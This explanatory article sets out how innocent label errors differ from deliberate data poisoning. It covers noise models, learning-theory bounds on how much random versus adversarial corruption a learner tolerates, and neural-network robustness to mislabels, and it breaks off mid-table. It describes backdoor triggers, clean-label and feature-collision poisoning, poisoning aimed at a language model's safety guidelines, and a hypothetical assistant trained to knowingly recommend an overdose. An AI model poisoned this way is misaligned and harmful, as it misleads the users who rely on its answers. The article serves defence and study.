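# Telling innocent errors from malicious data in machine learning training sets

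## What separates an innocent error from malicious or value-laden training data?

A machine learning system derives its behaviour from examples, called the training data or training set, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training sets nearly always contain some bad examples. People mistype, sensors fail and scripts corrupt files. Occasionally someone inserts or alters examples on purpose to change the resulting system, which security researchers call data poisoning. Other examples contain no mistakes but show conduct, such as deceit, that a developer would not want the system to copy.

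### How a model learns from examples

In the simplest setting, a training example has an input and a label, which is the answer the model should learn to give, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers. Training compares the model's output with the label and computes a loss, which measures how badly the model fits the example. It then adjusts the numbers to reduce the average loss. The simplest loss is 1 when the output differs from the label and 0 when it matches, so the average over the training set is the share of labels that the model fails to reproduce.

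That calculation uses whatever label the dataset contains, whether or not it is true. For this reason, Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, distinguishes a model's risk from its disagreement rate. Risk is the model's error rate on honestly labelled examples, while the disagreement rate is its error rate on examples from a source that may be faulty. A developer with a faulty source can measure only disagreement, and has to hope that a model that agrees with the data is also correct.

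Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, do most of their training by predicting what comes next in a text. This requires no human labeller, because the next words are already in the text. The first and broadest stage, pretraining, uses a very large corpus, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning is later training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. A stray web page usually enters at pretraining, where no person is likely to read it.

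### Two questions about a bad example

A web page that gives a drug dose as 500 mg instead of the correct 50 mg is not suspicious for that reason alone, because the author may have made an innocent mistake. Tenfold errors happen in hospitals too. *Dose error reduction software in medication safety risk management* analysed 21 medication-error reports from a neonatal intensive care unit and found six decimal errors, five of which led to a tenfold infusion rate. *Promoting Appropriate Use of Drugs in Children* traces dosing errors of tenfold or more to miscalculation or a misplaced decimal point. Clinical staff made those errors, and web authors may make them at a different rate.

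Someone may also have written the same page maliciously, planting the number in the hope that a company would train a medical chatbot on it. Or the author may know that 50 mg is right and recommend 500 mg anyway, out of bravado or indifference to the reader, which would make the page a sample of knowingly reckless advice.

How an example got into the training set is a separate question from what it contains. It may have been included by mistake or because someone wanted to influence the model. It may contain a false statement, material irrelevant to the task, or a demonstration of behavior.

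| What the example contains | Nobody meant to change the model | Someone meant to change the model |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement | An author types 500 mg for 50 mg | An attacker plants 500 mg |
| Irrelevant matter | A scraper copies a cookie notice into a set of drug leaflets | An attacker pads examples with unrelated words to confuse a filter |
| A demonstration of conduct | A forum user boasts of telling friends to take ten times the dose | An attacker writes dialogues in which an assistant knowingly recommends the overdose |

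An innocent error is a wrong or irrelevant example that nobody added in order to change the model. Malicious data are examples that someone chose or altered for that purpose. Value-laden data express or demonstrate a good or bad disposition, regardless of their accuracy or their author's intent.

An error in training data is innocent if its author was not targeting the model, even if he was lying to someone else. For example, a quack might inflate the recommended dose on his website to sell more tablets. He is lying to his customers, but if a developer happens to copy the site into a training set, the false dose is still an innocent error because nobody is attacking the model.

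The training calculation uses only the text, not the motive behind it. If the typing slip and the planted falsehood were identical and appeared at the same point in training, they would produce the same loss and the same change in the model. Intent can make a difference only through features of the data, such as the number of copies, the choice of subject or the wording. The reckless page would probably have a different effect from the other two, because its recklessness shows in the surrounding sentences and the model trains on those as well.

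### Kinds of innocent error

Most of the theory concerns label noise, which means wrong labels on training examples, whatever the cause. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets (2019)* illustrates the main types with animals. When errors are completely random, any class can be mistaken for any other, so a lion may be labeled "tree". Class-dependent errors occur between similar classes, so annotators confuse lions with leopards but not with trees. Input-dependent errors depend on the individual example, as when an annotator mistakes a big yellowish cat for a lion but does not make that mistake with a black one.

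The survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks (2020)* uses a transition matrix T to describe label errors that depend at most on the true class. Each entry T(i, j) is the probability that an example whose true label is i ends up with the label j. Take three classes (lion, leopard, tree) and an error rate of 20%. Under uniform noise, about 80 of every 100 lions keep their label, 10 are labeled leopards and 10 are labeled trees. Under class-dependent noise, 80 might keep their label while the other 20 are all labeled leopards. The number of errors is the same, but the second set gives a model weak, consistent evidence that lions are leopards. According to *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging (2025)*, robust models tolerate uniform noise, whereas class-dependent noise at a rate of 20% can reduce test accuracy by up to about 20%.

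A single matrix can't describe input-dependent errors, because the error probability varies from one input to the next. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise (2026)* gives medical image diagnosis as the standard case, since some scans are harder to read than others. With two classes, the usual requirement is that, for any given input, the chance of a positive being mislabeled negative and the chance of a negative being mislabeled positive add up to less than 1. If they added up to exactly 1, the recorded label would be equally likely to be positive whichever class was correct, so it would carry no information.

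Systematic errors share a common cause and repeat in the same direction. For example, a script that strips full stops from drug leaflets turns "50.0 mg" into "500 mg" for every drug whose dose is printed that way, even though the leaflets' writers made no mistake. Labels from an earlier model can also be systematically wrong. Diochnos points out that such a model may be biased on part of its subject matter and mislabel more than half of the examples there.

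A systematic error looks far more like an attack than a random error does, because it produces many bad examples in one region that are all consistent with each other. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, offers a rule of thumb for systems already in use. Gradual change in performance suggests that the incoming data are drifting naturally, while abrupt, dramatic change suggests that someone is interfering. But the same guidance lists an upstream switch of units from miles to kilometres as a cause of natural drift, and that change would presumably show up overnight. The rule can therefore give grounds for suspicion, but it can't establish whether someone interfered.

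Papers also differ in what they mean by "not at random". *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* uses it for an entirely innocent category of noise that includes the yellowish cat, while Diochnos reserves it for corruption that an adversary may choose. A pattern in the errors doesn't prove intent, whichever term is used for it.

### What poisoning aims at

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies poisoning attacks by their objective. An availability attack degrades the whole model until it is useless. In the drug example, the attacker would scatter wrong doses over hundreds of medicines. Such attacks tend to be noticeable because they lower the model's accuracy on ordinary measures. An attacker who relies on flipping labels may also need to control a large percentage of the data.

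A targeted attack changes the model's answers to a few chosen inputs, such as questions about the dose of one drug, and leaves its other answers unchanged. A backdoor changes the answer only when the input contains a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For example, the model might answer "50 mg" to nearly everyone and "500 mg" only when the question contains the trigger. The first published attack of this type, BadNets in 2017, added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a target class. The classifier learned to assign any image with the patch to that class. Overall accuracy gives little warning of targeted attacks or backdoors, since the model still works normally for almost every user.

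An attacker may also aim to change how a model behaves. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI (2026)* lists disrupting a language model's safety guidelines as a possible goal of poisoning, along with lowering the model's accuracy and biasing its answers.

Flipping labels is a crude way to poison training data. In clean-label poisoning, every example carries a label that a human checker would accept. Attackers often have to work this way because they don't control the labels. NIST gives the example of malware detection, where anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, but antivirus software or another outside process assigns the label.

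A training example can do harm even when its label is correct. *A Survey on Poisoning Attacks Against Supervised Machine Learning* (Qiu, 2022) describes one such method, called feature collision. The attacker picks a target image that the model should misclassify, then slightly alters an ordinary training image from another class. The altered image looks the same to a person, but the network's numerical representation of it is now close to that of the target. When the model learns the correct label for the altered image, it tends to apply that label to the target too. *SAGE (2026)* notes that such an attack survives inspections that would immediately expose a flipped label. For backdoor attacks, NIST reports that clean-label versions, which leave the labels correct, typically need more poisoned examples.

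An attacker can do something similar with text without any hidden alteration. Suppose a few unusual patients really need 500 mg, and an attacker posts fifty accurate case reports about them. Each report would pass a fact-check, but together they would overrepresent these patients, and a model trained on the collection could come to treat the exceptional dose as the usual one.

### Why theorists separate noise from poisoning

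Diochnos distinguishes poisoning from noise in two ways, though early theoretical work sometimes treated poisoning as an extreme case of noise. First, a poisoner may choose which examples to corrupt, whereas under noise chance determines which examples are open to corruption. Second, the number of examples a poisoner can add or alter is fixed in advance. Noise has no such limit, and the adversary, if there is one, acts as opportunities arise.

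Suppose a biased coin is tossed for each of ten training examples, and heads means the example can be corrupted. Heads comes up at positions 4, 5, 6 and 10. Under random classification noise, those four labels flip. Under malicious noise, an adversary may replace those four examples with anything, but cannot change the other six. A poisoner who can corrupt four examples can choose the four that would do the most damage. In the drug example, that probably means targeting a medicine that only a handful of pages mention, rather than a common painkiller with thousands of correct pages to outweigh the false information.

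Diochnos separates noise from poisoning by whether an adversary can choose which examples to corrupt, not by whether there is malice. Malicious noise counts as noise, even though an adversary is involved, because the adversary does not choose which examples are corrupted. Nasty noise counts as poisoning despite its name, because the adversary sees the whole dataset and picks which examples to replace. Diochnos presents this division as a convention for his own chapter, but it is useful because a learner can withstand much more random error than adversarial error.

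Real attackers may fall somewhere between the two descriptions. *Resilient Linear Classification* (Park, Weimer and Lee, 2017) describes an attacker who can read everything in a hospital's central data store but can alter only the records from devices with a particular vulnerability. The attacker chooses which of those records to alter but doesn't control which devices are vulnerable. The older malicious-noise model assumes the same rate of corruption in positive and negative examples. The paper instead sets a separate limit for each class, because a shrewd attacker need not corrupt both at the same rate.

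### Where the categories cross

Accurate data can be malicious, as an early attack on spam filters showed. NIST describes how researchers wrote spam emails containing long runs of words that appear in legitimate mail. Each message was correctly labeled as spam, but a filter trained on them learned to associate those words with spam and began to reject legitimate mail.

Innocent data can be value-laden in the same way. Novels contain poisoners, court records contain fraud, and people on forums give advice they know to be bad, but none of these writers had a language model in mind. Accuracy doesn't distinguish value-laden data from innocent errors either. A post that reads "the proper dose is 50 mg, but I tell everyone 500 because it's funny" states the correct dose but shows contempt for the reader. A conscientious pharmacist might ask about the patient's weight and kidneys before answering,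 then mistype the number. Correcting the number fixes the pharmacist's page completely, but the post has no wrong figure to correct. A model might learn the attitude in the post and possibly apply it well beyond the subject of drugs, since fine-tuning on narrow examples of bad conduct can produce broadly harmful behaviour, an effect called emergent misalignment.

Training data can also be both malicious and value-laden. NIST names the attack on Microsoft's chatbot Tay as the first real-world poisoning attack. Microsoft released Tay on Twitter in 2016, where it learned from its conversations with users, and took it down after less than a day. What Tay learned was more offensive than false, so a check for false statements would have missed most of it.

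### What each kind calls for

A developer who finds the 500 mg page will often not know its history. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* assumes that poisoned data is hard to tell from a merely noisy corpus, and that the corpus is too large for anyone to check. The paper makes this assumption in describing an attack and does not test it experimentally, but it is a reasonable place to start. The first step is the same in either case, so the developer can change 500 to 50, or drop the page, before deciding whether the error was deliberate. The Australian Cyber Security Centre acknowledges that third-party data may be inaccurate by accident or through malice, and advises developers to verify data and deal with anything abnormal before they store it.

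The cases then differ in what they imply about the rest of the data. An isolated typing slip is little evidence of errors on other pages. A systematic error requires a search, but an easy one, because whoever repairs the script can rerun it on every leaflet and nobody is trying to hide the damage. A planted page suggests that someone had a plan and probably planted more pages, perhaps worded differently to escape a search for copies. In an incident on VirusTotal, a service that classifies malicious software, attackers submitted similar but not identical samples of a ransomware family, causing the service to misclassify the family. One technique for such cases, which NIST calls poison forensics, traces the model's misbehaviour back to the training examples responsible.

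When the data is malicious, developers also need to find the person responsible. In the real incidents that NIST lists, the attackers prepared their material after the model's release and counted on its developers to keep updating it with new data. If developers delete the bad examples but leave the source open, the attacker can try again. The Australian Cyber Security Centre therefore recommends keeping provenance records, a history of where data came from and what changed, in a signed ledger that allows additions but not deletions. The ledger also preserves evidence that a developer might erase while correcting an error. Overwriting 500 with 50 corrects the dose, but it may destroy the account name and edit time that would have led to the other pages.

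## How many errors can a learner tolerate if they are random, and how many if an adversary picks them?

A learner, meaning the algorithm that turns training examples into a model, can tolerate far more random errors than errors chosen by an adversary. Suppose a developer wants a classifier that is right more than 90% of the time. If labels are flipped at random, a large enough training set will still yield that classifier even when nearly half the labels are wrong. If an adversary can rewrite a randomly selected share of the examples, no method can guarantee that accuracy once the share reaches about 9%. If the adversary also selects which examples to rewrite, the limit drops to about 5%. These figures come from learning theory and depend on a particular definition of learning.

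### What counts as learning

Leslie Valiant proposed the definition in 1984, and it is called "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. Servedio (2025), in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*, illustrates it with a child looking through a picture book while an adult says which animals are dogs. The child has to find a rule that also works on new pictures. In the formal version, a fixed source supplies examples at random, a true rule labels them, and the learner has to choose a rule from a known collection that includes the true one. The chosen rule then has to work on new cases from the same source.

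"Approximately" means that the chosen rule may be wrong on a small share of cases, written ε, because ruling out every rare exception could require seeing almost every possible case. "Probably" means that the learner may fail altogether with a small probability, written δ, because its sample may be unrepresentative. Angluin and Laird (1988), in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, imagine a customs official learning to recognise smugglers. If the official may be wrong about 20% of travellers, and the service wants to be 98% sure that one training period will be enough, then ε is 0.2 and δ is 0.02.

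The definition doesn't specify which cases are common and which are rare, so a PAC learner has to succeed whatever the source. Servedio justifies this requirement on the grounds that people may know little about the conditions in which a learner will have to work. The requirement matters because the most pessimistic results use sources that theorists built to be difficult.

With clean data and a finite collection of N rules, the learner can discard every rule that contradicts an example and keep any rule that remains. A rule with an error rate above ε remains after m examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, so (1/ε) ln(N/δ) examples are enough to eliminate all such rules with probability at least 1 − δ. For a thousand rules, an ε of 10% and a δ of 5%, that comes to about 100 examples. But a single wrong label can contradict the true rule and leave the learner with no rules.

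### Why random errors leave the true rule in first place

Angluin and Laird fixed the procedure by having it look for the rule that contradicts the fewest examples instead of one that contradicts none. They analysed it under random classification noise, in which each label flips independently with the same probability η. They required η to be below one half, since at one half the labels carry no information.

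Suppose a rule is wrong on a share e of cases. It can disagree with a recorded label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which happens with probability e(1 − η), or the rule is right and the label is wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)η. Adding the two and rearranging gives the disagreement that a developer would observe on average:

η + (1 − 2η)e

If 20% of labels are wrong at random, a rule with a true error of 10% disagrees with 26% of the labels: 8% where only the rule is wrong and 18% where only the label is wrong. The true rule disagrees with 20%.

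| True error of the rule | Observed disagreement if 20% of labels are wrong | Observed disagreement if 40% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% |
| 10% | 26% | 42% |
| 30% | 38% | 46% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

As long as η is below one half, the factor (1 − 2η) is positive, so a rule with more true errors always has a higher expected disagreement. The ranking of the rules therefore stays the same, with the true rule first. Diochnos points out that this holds even if the collection doesn't contain the true rule, in which case the rule with the fewest true errors comes first.

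Noise does squeeze the ranking together, though. The ten points that separate a perfect rule from one with 10% error shrink to six points at 20% noise and to two points at 40%. Chance variation in an observed rate falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so telling apart two rates that are five times closer takes 25 times as much data. In Diochnos's statement of the bound, the learner succeeds with

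2 ln(2N/δ) / (ε²(1 − 2η)²)

examples, where an upper limit on η can stand in for η itself. For the thousand rules above, this is about 2,100 examples without noise, 5,900 at 20% noise (2.8 times as many) and 53,000 at 40% (25 times). At 49% the multiplier reaches 2,500, so "nearly half" is true in principle and expensive in practice. The number of rules matters much less, since a million rules instead of a thousand would add about 65%. All of these are amounts that suffice, and a learner may need fewer. Laird had already calculated a better bound in 1987, which grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

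The learner doesn't have to know the noise rate in advance. The true rule's expected disagreement is exactly η, so the lowest disagreement in the collection estimates η. Angluin and Laird's procedure first guesses an upper limit of 1/4 for η, tests the guess on fresh examples, and moves on to 3/8, 7/16 and so on until a guess passes. A developer could therefore estimate how many labels are wrong without having any labels known to be right, if the true rule is in the collection and the errors are uniform.

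Knowing how many labels are wrong is not enough to identify them. In the case with 20% noise and a rule that has 10% error, the rule disagrees with an average of 26 labels in every 100. Of these, 18 are wrong labels and 8 are correct labels on which the rule is mistaken. Another 2 wrong labels agree with the rule and would go unnoticed.

Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take impractically long, even for simple rules of the form "all of these features must be present". Angluin and Laird proved that the search is NP-hard in that case, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every input. They also showed how to avoid this search for a larger family of rules, using an algorithm that tests the components of a rule one at a time instead of whole rules.

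### When some cases attract more errors than others

Massart noise is a theoretical model of input-dependent error in which each input has its own error rate, and no rate exceeds a fixed limit below one half. It lies between uniform random noise and errors picked by an adversary, because the rates can follow a damaging pattern but each label is still flipped at random.

Under Massart noise, the true rule still disagrees with the fewest labels, because wherever a rival rule is wrong, the rival disagrees with more than half of the labels and the true rule with less than half. But the noise can change the ranking of the other rules. For example, one rule might err on 10% of cases, all in a region where 40% of labels are wrong, and another on 5% of cases, all in a region where every label is correct. The first rule would disagree with the labels only two percentage points more often than the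 true rule, while the second, though more accurate, would disagree five points more often.

The limit has to hold for every input, and an average below one half isn't enough. Angluin and Laird give an example with two abstract points, which can be restated with drugs. Suppose a learner must sort drugs into safe and unsafe, and both drugs in the training set are safe. A common drug accounts for 90% of the examples, and 48% of its labels are wrong. A rare drug accounts for the other 10%, and 60% of its labels are wrong. Overall, 49.2% of labels are wrong, so the true rule disagrees with 49.2% of them. A rule that calls only the rare drug unsafe disagrees with 47.2%. A learner that picks the rule with the fewest disagreements will therefore tend to pick the wrong one, and more data of the same kind will make that more likely.

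Fast algorithms are harder to find here than under uniform noise. Diochnos calls an algorithm by Diakonikolas and colleagues a major breakthrough. It learns halfspaces, which are rules that divide the inputs with a straight boundary. It guarantees an error of at most η + ε measured against the noisy labels, where η is the limit on the flip rates. This is different from guaranteeing an error below ε against the true labels.

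### An adversary who can only change labels

Malice alone does not explain the difference between 50% and 9%. In malicious classification noise, examples are still selected at random, but an adversary decides whether to flip each selected label and can base that decision on everything that has happened so far. Sloan proved that the rule with the fewest disagreements still succeeds, with the same bound on the number of examples as under random classification noise.

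Diochnos explains the proof by starting from a sample in which every selected label is flipped and then letting the adversary undo some of the flips. Each time a label is corrected, the true rule disagrees with one fewer example. A rival rule's disagreements also fall by one if it classifies that example correctly, but rise by one if it doesn't. The true rule's lead over its rivals therefore never shrinks, so the adversary can do no better than leave all the flips in place, as random noise would. The same bound covers Massart noise, since an adversary could imitate it by flipping selected labels more often on some inputs than on others.

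### What changes when the adversary can replace the whole example

Malicious noise, which Valiant introduced in 1985, lets the adversary replace both the input and the label of a selected example. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, assume that this adversary knows the true rule, the source and the internal state of the learner, and has unlimited computing power. They chose this worst case partly because a guarantee against it also covers innocent faults. Errors may be rare in a real computing system, but a hardware failure can corrupt data in ways that nobody predicted.

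They proved that no learner can reach an error below ε for every source if the malicious noise rate is ε/(1 + ε) or more. Diochnos gives a compact version of the argument, which the two drugs can illustrate again. Suppose now that 90% of honest examples concern the common drug and 10% the rare one. Two candidate rules both label the common drug safe, but one labels the rare drug safe and the other labels it unsafe. A learner that needs an error below 10% has to find out which rule is true, because being wrong about the rare drug gives an error of 10%.

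Now suppose the adversary can change 100 of 1,100 examples, chosen at random. The other 1,000 are honest, so about 900 concern the common drug and about 100 label the rare one correctly. The adversary replaces all 100 of its examples with wrongly labeled examples of the rare drug. The learner then receives about 100 examples that call the rare drug safe and 100 that call it unsafe.

If the other rule had been true, the adversary would have inserted the opposite label and the learner would have received the same mixture. An algorithm that picks the right rule with some probability in one situation therefore picks the wrong rule with the same probability in the other. Collecting 1.1 million examples would not help, because the proportions stay the same.

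In general, honest examples of the disputed case arrive at a rate of (1 − η)ε and false ones at a rate of η. The adversary needs the two to be equal:

(1 − η)ε = η, which gives η = ε/(1 + ε)

This is 9.1% for an ε of 10% and 0.99% for an ε of 1%. An adversary who has the chance to corrupt more examples than that can leave the extra ones unchanged. Kearns and Li's own proof uses separate sources for positive and negative examples, and in their summary, 90% accuracy requires errors in less than about 10% of the training examples.

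An adversary who can replace inputs does more damage than random noise at the same error rate by concentrating the errors. If 9.1% of labels flipped at random, about nine of every 100 labels on the rare drug would be wrong, and the correct labels would still be a large majority. The adversary instead puts all the errors on the rare drug, including those that would have fallen on the common one, so that half of the rare drug's labels are wrong.

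No learner can pass this ceiling, but that doesn't mean one can reach it. Kearns and Li showed that a rule with nearly the fewest disagreements is good enough, given sufficient data, only when the noise rate is below ε/4, or 2.5% in this example. The argument above also covers only rules that give each input a fixed answer. A rule that tossed a coin whenever it met the rare drug would get about half of those cases wrong, for an overall error of 5%.

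Random errors become as dangerous as adversarial ones when a learner receives only one kind of example. Kearns and Li proved that, for almost any class of rules, a learner restricted to positive examples has the same ceiling of ε/(1 + ε) under random classification noise if it knows only an upper limit on the noise rate. For example, if someone adds an unsafe prescription by mistake to a collection of safe ones, the collection has no examples labeled "unsafe" to outweigh the error.

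### An adversary who picks the examples

Under nasty noise, the adversary sees the whole dataset and also chooses which examples to replace. It replaces the same number on average as under malicious noise at the same rate, but it can remove the honest examples that contradict the false ones. Malicious noise in effect only adds false examples to a random remainder of honest ones. If 100 of 1,000 examples concern the rare drug, changing the labels on 50 of them splits the evidence evenly, so the adversary needs to corrupt only 5% of the data, compared with 9.1% under malicious noise.

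*Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports general limits from earlier work. For rules with fixed answers, and under mild conditions, the lowest error any learner can guarantee at noise rate η is η/(1 − η) with malicious noise and 2η with nasty noise.

Diochnos works through an attack of this kind on a learner that picks the rule with the fewest training errors. The inputs are lists of yes-or-no features, and the rules depend only on how many features are "yes". The learner groups the examples by that count and adopts the majority label for each count. This takes one pass through the data and works at any random noise rate below one half. An adversary with a budget slightly over ε/2 picks a set of counts that together cover at least ε of all cases, and flips just over half of the labels at each count. The learner then adopts the wrong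 label for each of those counts, so its error is at least ε. The attack needs a fairly large sample and enough features that no single count covers too many cases.

A learner that could reach 90% accuracy with 40% of its labels flipped at random may fall short of that accuracy when an adversary flips little more than 5%. Diochnos calls the effect catastrophic, which is fair by the PAC standard because the learner fails no matter how much data it has. In everyday terms the damage is moderate, since corrupting about 5% of the labels makes about 10% of the answers wrong.

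### Is nasty noise really worse than malicious noise?

If a learner has unlimited time, the amounts of random and adversarial noise it can tolerate differ only by a constant factor, because it can try every rule and keep the best one, which gives an error proportional to η under either kind of noise. Blanc and colleagues therefore compare efficient learners, whose running time stays manageable as the problem grows. For these learners, the difference between the two kinds of noise depends on whether the learner must handle every source of examples or just one.

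Malicious and nasty noise are essentially equivalent for a learner that must handle every source of examples. Whenever an efficient algorithm can learn a class of rules with malicious noise at some rate, another efficient algorithm can learn it with nasty noise at the same rate. The guaranteed error rises by roughly the noise rate η, so with 5% noise, an error of 5.3% could become about 10%. The equivalence holds because deleting examples, as a nasty adversary can, amounts to changing the source, and the learner already works for every source. The nasty adversary also sees all the data before acting, but an earlier result by Blanc and Valiant shows that this adds little.

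If the learner only has to handle one known source, for example one in which every input is equally likely, that reasoning no longer holds and the gap can be arbitrarily large. For any ratio, say 1,000, Blanc and colleagues construct a class of rules that an efficient algorithm learns to high accuracy despite malicious noise at some rate. With nasty noise at a thousandth of that rate, no efficient algorithm reaches even 51% accuracy on the same class. The proof assumes that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist. Cryptographers generally accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

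Each rule in the construction contains a secret key. Some examples each reveal one bit of an encoded version of the key, and the labels of the rest look random to anyone without the key. A malicious adversary can't remove all the honest examples of a bit, so the best way to corrupt it is to add an example of the same input with the opposite label. The true rule gives each input only one label, so at least one of the two examples must be false, but the learner can't tell which. It can mark that bit as unknown and use the code to narrow the key down to a short list of candidates, which it tests on the remaining examples.

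A nasty adversary can replace the honest examples, so nothing contradicts the false bit. Blanc and colleagues chose a code in which every key contains few 1s. The adversary changes every 1 to a 0, so all the keys look the same.

A contradictory pair therefore proves tampering but doesn't show which example is false. This holds only because the model has no other source of error. In a real dataset, two entries with opposite verdicts on the same drug for the same patient could just as well come from a typo or an honest disagreement between doctors.

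Blanc and colleagues also study learners that in effect throw both entries away, because adding a contradictory pair never affects their output. For these learners, nasty noise is at most about twice as hard as malicious noise. If one of them tolerates malicious noise at rate η, an efficient learner exists for nasty noise at any rate below η/2. The factor of two arises because a malicious adversary needs one example to cancel an honest one and another to insert a false one, while a nasty adversary does both with one replacement. But a learner of this type also loses the information about which answers are in doubt, and the key can't be recovered at the higher noise rate without it. Blanc and colleagues describe their construction as artificial and leave open whether any natural learning problem behaves in this way.

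Nasty noise can also defeat a common safeguard. With clean data, a learner can improve its chance of success by splitting the examples into batches, training a rule on each, and using a final batch to pick the best rule. Blanc and colleagues show that this can fail when an adversary has seen all the batches, because the final batch is no longer an independent check on the others. They also find a more complicated procedure that works. A developer who tests a model on held-back data from the same suspect source has a similar problem.

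### What the theorems leave open about neural networks

Diochnos puts methods for training deep networks on noisy labels outside the scope of his chapter, and the theorems don't transfer easily to those networks. The favourable results apply to a learner that finds the rule with the fewest disagreements with the training labels, in a collection small enough for the amount of data. If a network is flexible enough to reproduce every training label, right or wrong, many perfect fits are possible, and ranking them by disagreements can't show which one training will produce. Training also adjusts the network in small steps and may never find the best rule in the collection. A network might therefore do better or worse with random errors than Angluin and Laird's bound suggests.

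Kearns and Li's ceiling applies to every learning algorithm, including neural networks. It means that for any algorithm, some combination of source and adversary will defeat it. But a particular network won't necessarily fail on a particular collection of web pages because 10% of them are malicious. The real source may look nothing like the two-drug example, and the real attacker may know very little about the training run.

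Staying below the ceiling is little reassurance, because PAC learning measures error averaged over all cases. Suppose 10,000 training examples include five about one obscure drug, and an attacker changes the labels on three of them. A learner that goes by the majority will be wrong about that drug and right about everything else. Its overall error is 0.05%, low enough for almost any choice of ε, even though the attack succeeded.

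## What do ordinary mistakes and irrelevant data do to a neural network?

A neural network can learn to classify images well even when most of its training labels are wrong, provided the errors are scattered at random and enough correct labels remain. People's real mistakes can reduce accuracy much more at the same error rate, because similar images get the same wrong label. Irrelevant text mostly wastes a language model's training, but a model trained only on such text for a while can learn unwanted behavior from it.

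### Why scattered errors cancel

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) kept one correctly labeled copy of each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and added up to 100 copies with labels drawn at random from the ten digits. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, trained on this data still read 91% of new digits correctly.

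At the highest noise level, an image of a 7 has 101 labels, one correct and 100 random. A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 of the labels are "7" and each other digit appears about 10 times. Some 89% of the labels are wrong, but "7" is still the most common. The usual loss for classifiers is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the label frequencies, so the network minimizes this loss by giving "7" a probability of 10.9% and every other digit 9.9%, which makes the correct digit its top answer.

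Each training step averages the adjustments computed from a batch of examples. Adjustments from random labels point in many directions and roughly cancel, while those from correct labels are similar and add up. Rolnick and colleagues found that larger batches made a network more robust to label noise. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, more noise shrank the correct adjustment without changing its direction, and accuracy did not fall.

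A network needs more correct labels as the proportion of random ones grows. With ten random labels for every correct one, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels to read 90% of digits correctly, and with fifty it needed about 10,000. Networks tolerated fewer random labels on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks, a network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, a network trained with five random labels per correct one had the right answer among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

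Accuracy held up even when Rolnick and colleagues skewed the errors towards particular wrong digits, until the most common wrong label was almost as frequent as the correct one. In all of these experiments, though, the wrong label could depend on an image's class but not on anything else about the image, so a neat 7 was as likely to be mislabeled as a scrawled one.

Later theory supports the result within the same limits. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (Priebe, Huang and colleagues, 2022) proves that certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if the error rate is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. For ten classes the threshold is 90%, the rate at which an example is equally likely to carry any of the ten labels, whatever its true class. The proof assumes that the training set grows without limit and that errors are spread evenly across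 the wrong classes.

### How a network comes to memorise wrong labels

A large network can also fit wrong labels one by one. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one, which left no pattern to learn. A network with 1.65 million adjustable numbers still reproduced all 50,000 training labels. It scored 9.8% on new images, no better than guessing, compared with about 86% when trained on the true labels with the same settings. When the researchers randomised the labels in ImageNet, which has over a million images, another network reproduced 95% of them.

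*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why this puzzled theorists. The classical guarantees don't cover networks that can fit anything, yet these networks did well on new images when trained on real labels.

When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks again fitted all of them, and the error rate on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels. Zhang and colleagues replaced correct labels, so more noise left fewer correct examples, whereas Rolnick and colleagues kept the correct examples and added mislabelled ones in their experiments on diluted labels. This difference can explain why the results seem to conflict, since Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more harm than gaining wrong ones.

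Memorisation usually comes late in training. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) cites several experiments with artificial errors in which networks first fitted the correctly labeled examples and only gradually memorised the rest. This happens partly because training averages the adjustments from many examples. Thousands of correctly labeled trucks all push the network to link wheels and a cargo bed to "truck", so the first steps reduce the loss on all of them together. A truck labeled "frog" pushes for a change that almost no other example supports. Once the network handles ordinary trucks, they produce little loss and therefore little further change. The mislabeled truck then has more influence, and the network eventually fits it after repeated passes through the data.

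Developers can take advantage of the delay by stopping training early, or by treating examples that remain hard to fit as suspect. But Zhang and colleagues found that stopping early could help some networks and did not necessarily help others.

Even a network that has memorised random labels may have learned something useful. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (2020) describes networks trained first on random labels and then on fresh images. The first stage sometimes helped the second, because the network had learned properties of the images. It could also hurt, because the network's later layers had specialised in the random labels.

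### The mistakes people really make

To study natural errors, Wei and colleagues paid three online workers to relabel each CIFAR-10 training image. Individual workers were wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote reduced the rate to 9%. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 finer classes, only one worker labeled each image, and 40% of the labels were wrong. About a fifth of the snake and worm images carried the other animal's label. Some of the errors were debatable. For example, a photograph of a man holding a flatfish is officially labeled "flatfish", but workers tended to call it "man".

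The researchers then built artificial versions of these errors, matching the human rate of confusion between each pair of classes but choosing the affected images at random. They trained the same type of network on both sets of labels. The table's figures for artificial errors are the human figures plus the reported gap.

| Share of CIFAR-10 labels that are wrong | Accuracy with artificial errors | Accuracy with human errors |
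|---|---|---|
| 9% (majority vote) | 92.1% | 87.8% |
| 17% (one worker per image) | 91.0% | 85.0% |
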